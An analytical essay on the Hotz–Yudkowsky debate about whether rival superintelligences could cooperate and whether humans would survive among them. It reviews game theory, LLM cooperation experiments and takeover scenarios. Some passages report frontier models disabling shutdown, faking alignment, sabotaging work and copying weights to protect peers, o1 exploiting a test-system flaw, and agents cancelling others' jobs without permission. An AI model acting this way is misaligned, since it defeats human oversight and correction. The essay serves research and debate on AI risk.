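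A much harder objection to answer is that an AI may not run the code it shows. It could submit a program that negotiates honestly, accept the deal and attack anyway. To prevent this, the AIs would have to put the disputed resources under the program's control, and each would have to check that the other had done so. Secure hardware could help. Many phones contain a separate processor with a secret key that the rest of the phone can't read, and a similar chip could sign a report of what software a machine is running. But both AIs would have to trust whoever made the chip.

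Online commenters on the debate suggested ways around that. One AI could send the other a program that takes 10 seconds on a known chip and 20 on the fastest known simulation of it. An answer after 10.5 seconds would suggest that the program ran on the real chip, unless the other side had secretly built something faster. The two AIs could also design a third AI together, check that the finished machine matched the design, and let it enforce the deal.

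Nobody has shown that any of this works between capable opponents who want to cheat, and none of it would reveal a secret data centre or weapon outside the agreement. Even the theory has large gaps. Critch and colleagues couldn't settle what happens when a FairBot-like program meets the friendlier-sounding one. But these are practical problems, which superintelligences would be better than people at solving, so they don't support 99 percent confidence that cooperation is impossible. Yudkowsky's confidence that superintelligences will manage it also goes beyond what anyone has shown.

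The same methods weaken Yudkowsky's claim that humans would have no part in such deals. People can't show anyone their source code, but they can submit a negotiating program, as an AI can. Humans would be left out mainly because they had little to offer or to threaten with. Barasz and colleagues also designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot but betrays a program that always cooperates. An AI that followed this rule would exploit people who were sure to cooperate whatever it did.

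### Whether cooperation requires alignment

Near the end of the debate, Hotz argued that AIs could cooperate only if they had solved alignment. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence could of course solve it. Hotz asked whether humans would be safe if alignment had no solution. Yudkowsky said that such a universe would be very strange and that we don't live in one. Hotz replied that we probably do.

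Most deals don't require alignment. FairBot checks only what its opponent will do in one situation, not what the opponent's goals are, just as two companies can sign a contract while each wants the other to go bankrupt. Hotz's point is stronger for ambitious deals. If two AIs build a third to enforce their agreement, they have to know that it will do what they designed it to do. That is an alignment problem, and it is much harder than trusting a short negotiating program.

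This argument also conflicts with the rest of Hotz's case, which depends on some AIs working loyally for humans. If even superintelligences can't make an AI reliably serve a purpose, people have little reason to think their own AIs will stay loyal.

### Repeated dealings and coalitions

Real AIs would usually deal with each other more than once. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that repeating a game, or linking it to similar games, can make cooperation stable. Suppose two players with the scores above cooperate until one betrays the other, and then betray each other in every later round. After each round, the game continues with probability p. A player who always cooperates can expect 3/(1 − p) points in total. A player who betrays in the first round gets 5 points, then 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + p/(1 − p). Cooperating is at least as good whenever p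 is one half or more, even if neither player can read the other's code.

Repeated interaction doesn't deter a betrayal that would destroy the victim, because the victim couldn't retaliate. Hotz's one-shot game is therefore a reasonable model of a decisive surprise attack, but a poor model of trade, shared computing or a long campaign against a common enemy, where a partner that cheats early loses the benefits of later cooperation.

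Hotz's balance of power also needs AIs to cooperate. If three AIs had strengths of 40, 30 and 30, the strongest could defeat either of the others one-on-one, so the weaker two would have to join forces to stop it. If they couldn't trust each other at all, it would defeat them one at a time and become the singleton that Hotz fears. But AIs that can form an alliance against a dangerous AI can also form one against humans. In the debate, Hotz described factions of AIs joining together and dividing up what the losers had.

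Hotz could answer that defensive alliances are easier to form, because each member knows that it will be the next victim. That is plausible, and it would mean that AIs could cooperate against an aggressor without cooperating against humans. However, the reason Yudkowsky gives for AIs to attack humans is also defensive, since AIs that feared new rivals would share an interest in stopping people from building them. Hotz would have to explain why fear of another AI can hold an alliance together when fear of human AI labs can't.

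### What current AI agents do

Experiments with language models test only parts of this dispute. The models are well short of superintelligence and usually get their goals from a prompt. In most of the games, the experimenters also guarantee something Hotz doubts, either that contracts are binding or that the code a player shows is the code that runs.

In the one-shot dilemma, recent models behave as Hotz predicts. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models play four games of this kind against one another, with instructions to maximize their own points. On a scale from 0 (everyone betrays) to 100 (everyone cooperates), the models scored 7. The oldest model, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in most of the games, while the newer ones almost always betrayed.

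The same models cooperated much more when the rules gave them a reason to. The score rose to 59 when the same players had an 80 percent chance of meeting again after each round, to 70 when they could hand their choice to a mediator, and to 80 when they could sign contracts with payments attached. Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which higher-scoring models gradually replaced the others, and all three scores rose to 99 or more. The contracts and mediators worked because the experimenters enforced them, so those results don't refute Hotz's argument. The result for repeated games is better evidence against it, because the models cooperated without enforcement. But when partners changed every round and players could see only each other's records, the score was at most 32.

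Models can also read one another's code fairly well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would keep cooperating with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent when all the names in the code were scrambled. But misjudging about one program in eight would be disastrous if trusting the wrong AI meant being destroyed.

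Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the Chinese model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other and rewrite them over ten rounds. They told some agents to avoid deception, some to use it, and some only to maximize their score. They also simulated which types would spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both an honest population and a deceptive one were stable. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, the score-maximizers took over. The programs relied less on reading their opponents' code after the first round, as the agents adapted to what had happened in earlier rounds.

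Glass tested strategies written in plain English, using a language model to determine what each strategy would do given the other's text. A player could share a sum of money or keep it all. Seven of the nine strategies based their choice on the other strategy's text, and they all finished ahead of the two that didn't. The strategy that always shared came eighth, and the one that always kept the money came last. But a strategy's text couldn't misrepresent what the strategy would do, because the model carried out whatever the text described.

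Agents do worse in more realistic work. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five models in 77 scenarios where several people's requests competed for something scarce, such as a computing budget or clinic appointments. It compared one agent serving everybody with a team in which each person had their own agent. When agents shared a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, compared with 64 percent for a single agent. When the agents couldn't communicate, the teams achieved 7 percent. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other agents' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

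These results fit Hotz's picture of AIs with different owners getting in each other's way. But poor organization seems to have caused much of the trouble. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that did anything fell from 82 to 25 percent. Adding an agent to lead the team helped at every size. At the clinic, better instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the single agent's 84.3 percent. More capable AIs might organize themselves without such help.

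AI agents can fail to coordinate even when they have no reason to betray each other. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to divide themselves between shared resources. Groups running on a model called Sol completed 6 of 8 jobs on average. Giving each agent a different private number raised the average to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.12. The agents apparently needed a way to make different choices from one another, which is a simple problem to fix.

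The closest evidence for AIs siding with each other against people comes from *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, which tested eight models from American and Chinese companies. All of them sometimes acted to protect another model, though nobody had given them that goal. They inserted errors into their work, disabled shutdown processes, pretended to be aligned, and copied model weights out of the system. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that the models might be imitating human loyalty, avoiding harm to other agents in general, or showing "something resembling AI solidarity".

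Hotz and Yudkowsky both assumed that AIs would cooperate only if it served their goals. If models trained on similar human writing tend to protect one another anyway, they could unite without contracts or proofs, and the prisoner's dilemma would be less of an obstacle than Hotz thinks. But the models in these tests gave up little by helping another AI, whereas superintelligences competing for the same resources would have much more to lose.

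## Would humans be safe among rival AIs, and how was the debate judged?

Near the end of the debate, Patel asked why humans would be safe even if Hotz were right that superintelligent AIs will never join forces. Hotz replied that nature still exists although humans dominate it, and that AIs might like people enough to keep some around. Neither answer has anything to do with competition between AIs. His better reasons were that people and their own AIs would fight back, and that Jupiter would be an easier source of atoms.

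Hotz didn't think that minds far more capable than ours generally leave people alone. When he and Yudkowsky discussed aliens, Hotz assumed that their arrival would mean the end of humanity. Yudkowsky gave them perhaps a 5 percent chance of being nice.

### Earth or Jupiter first

Nate Soares, who later wrote a book with Yudkowsky, agrees with him that an AI would act against humans to stop them from building rivals. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares adds that an AI can harvest energy from both the Sun and Earth's living things. The argument about new rivals is strongest for the first superintelligence. It is weaker in the world Hotz describes, where many already exist and one more would change little.

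But competition gives AIs another reason to start with Earth. Hotz himself says that robots depend on chip factories and the industry behind them, all of which is on Earth. Jupiter is mostly hydrogen and helium, and escaping its gravity takes a speed of about 60 kilometres per second, compared with 11 for Earth. An AI with rivals would want the chips and power stations that already exist, if only to keep the others from getting them. It might need human workers until robots could replace them.

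Patel also asked why an AI that had built Dyson spheres (shells of solar collectors around stars) wouldn't then kill people. Hotz said this would happen slowly and was a problem for future generations. Yudkowsky replied that exponential growth doesn't work like that. According to a summary of the debate on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky founded, Hotz thought the AIs would come for Earth in about a thousand years.

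Figures in the same summary can test this. Humans use about 1.1 × 10^15 kilograms of material, while the Moon, Mars, Mercury, Jupiter's moons and the asteroid belt contain 1.44 × 10^24. Getting from the first figure to the second takes about 30 doublings, or about 150 years for machines that double every five years. The summary mistakenly gives 649 years. Its list also omits Jupiter itself, which is about 1,300 times heavier than everything on the list combined, but including Jupiter adds only about ten doublings.

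| Doubling time | Years to use up the list | Years with Jupiter included |
|---|---|---|
| 23 years (today's economy) | 700 | 930 |
| 5 years | 150 | 200 |
| 2 years (Hotz's forecast) | 60 | 80 |

A thousand years is about right if the AIs grow no faster than today's economy and use up Jupiter too. But at the two-year doubling that Hotz forecast, they would run out of other planets and moons within a human lifetime.

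These dates assume that the AIs start with as much material as humanity uses, grow at a constant rate, and leave Earth until last. If they started with 1,000 tonnes of machinery, they would need another 30 doublings, or 60 more years at Hotz's rate. A reader of the summary pointed out that the heat from taking planets apart would limit how fast the AIs could work. He thought this made an early start on Earth more attractive, and that living things might be taken apart first because biological machinery can multiply quickly.

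Energy would become a problem sooner than matter. Humans use about 20 trillion watts. After 13 doublings, or 26 years at Hotz's rate, machines on Earth would use as much power as the planet receives from the Sun, and their waste heat would make most of it too hot to live on. If the AIs moved into space instead, they could block Earth's sunlight. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg have designed a Dyson sphere with enough mirrors to surround the Sun. If its construction grew exponentially, Earth's sunlight would hardly change for 27 years and then fall almost to zero. The surface would freeze within months, even if the AIs never came back to Earth.

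### A little sunlight

The builders could leave a gap for Earth. Earth receives 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's output, and *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) compares that share to $77 out of the $170 billion held by Bernard Arnault, a luxury-goods billionaire. Arnault won't send you $77 merely because he can afford it, and Yudkowsky argues that an AI likewise wouldn't leave the gap merely because it would lose so little sunlight. If an AI did want people alive, the size of the solar system would hardly matter, because eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

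People might hope to trade with AIs for sunlight. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, a country that makes both hot dogs and buns faster than its neighbour still cuts its working time from 26 hours to 25 by trading. But this only shows that trading can be better than working alone, not that it is better than taking the neighbour's land, as Europeans took Native Americans' land.

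Some readers objected that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, more than a million times the $77. One reader cited a better argument from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, with whom Carl Shulman largely agrees. Christiano thinks superintelligences might care a little about what happens to people, which could be enough when sparing them would require giving up so little. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI is unlikely to care even that much. They add that an AI that did care might do so in a way people would hate, such as keeping them as pets.

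An AI could also be content with a few gigawatts and leave the rest of the Sun's energy alone. Yudkowsky expects companies to replace any such AI with a more ambitious one. As evidence that training produces persistence, he describes a hacking test of OpenAI's o1 model in which the target failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system and used it to start a new copy of the target that revealed the answer. Persistence at an assigned task is weak evidence that an AI would want all of the Sun's energy. But in Hotz's scenario, AIs that stopped growing would also fall behind their rivals.

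Competition makes it harder to keep open the gap that lets sunlight reach Earth. Each AI would lose almost nothing by leaving it open, but any one of them could fill it, so all of them would have to hold back. *On Eating the Sun* (2025) argues that rivals who can't coordinate have a strong incentive to use up the Sun quickly. If AIs can't make binding deals, as Hotz believes, they can't make one to protect Earth's sunlight. Even a stable balance might leave little to spare. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) accepts that such a balance is possible but suggests that the AIs might copy themselves until resources ran short.

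### Whether more AIs would help

Yudkowsky's most general argument was his comparison with perpetual motion, which he aimed at clever schemes for playing superintelligences off against each other.

This comparison is too strong, because energy conservation applies to every arrangement of gears, but no similar law prevents competition from producing good results that nobody intended. Bakers feed people they don't care about because those people pay. A small country can survive between two large ones because each would rather see it independent than controlled by the other. But this protection can disappear quickly. Britain and France fought over North America for decades, and many Native American nations gained by choosing between them. After France lost in 1763, those nations had much less to bargain with. Humans would be safe among rival AIs only while the rivals stayed evenly matched and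 at least one of them found humans useful.

The comparison also assumes that no AI is aligned. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the case where some are in *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, another page of their supplement. They write that if people could make one AI in ten good, humanity might create a great many AIs, hope that the good ones would strike a deal on its behalf, and get a tenth of the universe. They think humanity is nowhere near able to do this.

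*The Polarity Problem* uses the same figure to compare a singleton with a multipolar world. If each AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, a singleton has only that chance. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of n AIs is aligned is 1 − 0.9^n, which is 65 percent for ten AIs and 99.5 percent for fifty. This is probably the best argument for Hotz's preference for many AIs. But the chances aren't independent, because companies train their AIs in similar ways and could all make the same mistake. About 45 of the fifty AIs would also be unaligned, and the other five would have to protect people from them. If only one AI in a thousand were aligned, the chance of having at least one among fifty would be just 5 percent.

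The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares, though he agrees that superintelligence could well cause human extinction. His *Humble Superintelligence* (2026) suggests that people might design superintelligence to be humble, cautious and multilateral. That could make a world of many AIs much safer, but the safety would come from designing them successfully, and Hotz hoped competition would make that unnecessary.

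### Defending people with weaker AIs

The LessWrong summary makes the best case for Hotz's claim that people could fight back. If a superintelligence escaped, people would still have the AIs they had built on the way to it, including earlier versions of the same system, and most of the world's factories. They could also limit what each AI knew. An AI can design a chip from specifications and test results alone. If it has no memory between tasks, no outside communication and no idea what the chip is for, it can't easily plan a betrayal. An AI that runs a company needs to know much more, so the summary suggests breaking that job into safer tasks and leaving the rest to people.

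Another reader replied that a superintelligence could hide a radio backdoor in the chip and later take over the drones that used it. This is a serious problem if people use superintelligences as tools. It matters less with weaker AIs because people have a better chance of checking what they design, but weaker AIs are also less useful against a superintelligence.

The author also proposed that AIs prove software secure, as in Hotz's Azure example. Readers answered that complete specifications are extremely hard to write, that real hardware doesn't behave exactly as the software assumes, and that an attacker who can't hack a computer can attack it physically. One reader thought a group of superintelligences would be far more likely to use humans against other AIs than to let humans play them off against each other.

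Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that even good, capable AIs would often fail to stop out-of-control ones, because attack can be easier than defence and because people might not trust the defending AIs with the power they needed. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that a defending AI that answers to a company would have to obey the law, while its attacker would not.

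In *Michael Thiessen's Shortform*, Thiessen considers what an AI would need to do to protect his home. It would have to monitor and control a much larger area, possibly the whole world, because if it waited for an attack, another AI might cut off the power or destroy its processor with a laser. If Thiessen is right, Hotz's plan to give everyone an AI for self-defence would push each of those AIs towards becoming the singleton that Hotz fears.

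### How viewers judged the debate

The debate had 202,000 views on YouTube when Glasp recorded the figure. Most of the written reviews came from LessWrong and other communities with views close to Yudkowsky's, so they are a poor guide to what the whole audience thought.

Hotz was pleased with the debate. In *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), he wrote, "I'm so glad we reached an empirical point of disagreement", meaning whether superintelligences can escape the prisoner's dilemma. But Patel had already asked why humans would be safe even if Hotz was right that they can't.

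Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who shares much of Yudkowsky's concern, thought the first half of the debate went quite well but the second went badly as Hotz got into questions he hadn't prepared for. Mowshowitz found most of Yudkowsky's answers sound and wished Hotz had pressed him on the few that weren't. He also thought Yudkowsky spent too much effort arguing that AIs would cooperate with each other and not with humans, a claim that Yudkowsky didn't need and that many listeners would find hard to believe.

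Mowshowitz was most puzzled by the end of the debate, when Hotz described superintelligences fighting endlessly over resources and said he was fine with that. Mowshowitz thought this would clearly lead to a future with no humans and nothing that humans value. He couldn't see why Hotz found it comforting, unless all that mattered was that it would come too late to kill Hotz.

Mowshowitz's readers disagreed about whether Hotz could win by rebutting a single step in Yudkowsky's argument. One considered this an unfair way to debate. Another replied that rebutting one step does refute the claim that AI will kill everyone, though AI might still cause serious but limited harm. That is correct only if the argument depends on that step, and Yudkowsky denied that his argument depends on FOOM.

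Miessler (2023), in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, judged that Hotz had lost because his argument was unclear. He also complained that neither man identified a disagreement and stayed with it until they had settled it. Miessler understood Hotz to be arguing that people would have time to respond and that AIs had no reason to develop goals that conflict with human ones. The second claim is hard to reconcile with what Hotz had conceded to Leahy about power-seeking.

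Miessler found Yudkowsky's case frightening and probably right, but he saw one weakness in it. Few things work well on the first try, so he hoped that dangerous AIs would fail publicly before one succeeded. In his example, someone tells an AI agent to kill a person, and the agent rents a swarm of drones for $38,000. Similar attacks kill 37 more people within two days, and governments rush to pass new laws. This argument would have helped Hotz, who claimed that slow progress gives people time to solve the problem. But it depends on people seeing the early failures, and Yudkowsky had said in the debate that AIs would turn on humans once they calculated that they could win.

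*Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* agrees with Hotz that timing matters. But it says he treated uncertainty about when superintelligence will arrive as evidence that it is decades away, and went from saying things could turn out well to assuming they would. It says Yudkowsky didn't argue with much skill either. A reader of the LessWrong summary also found both men's central arguments weak, and said it was far from obvious that aligning neural networks is as hopeless as building a perpetual motion machine.

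Some viewers moved towards Hotz. One had expected human-level AI within one to three years, but by the end of the debate thought it was closer to ten years away. Another agreed with Hotz overall, but thought a world of competing superintelligences was very unlikely because AIs with no sense of self to protect would merge.
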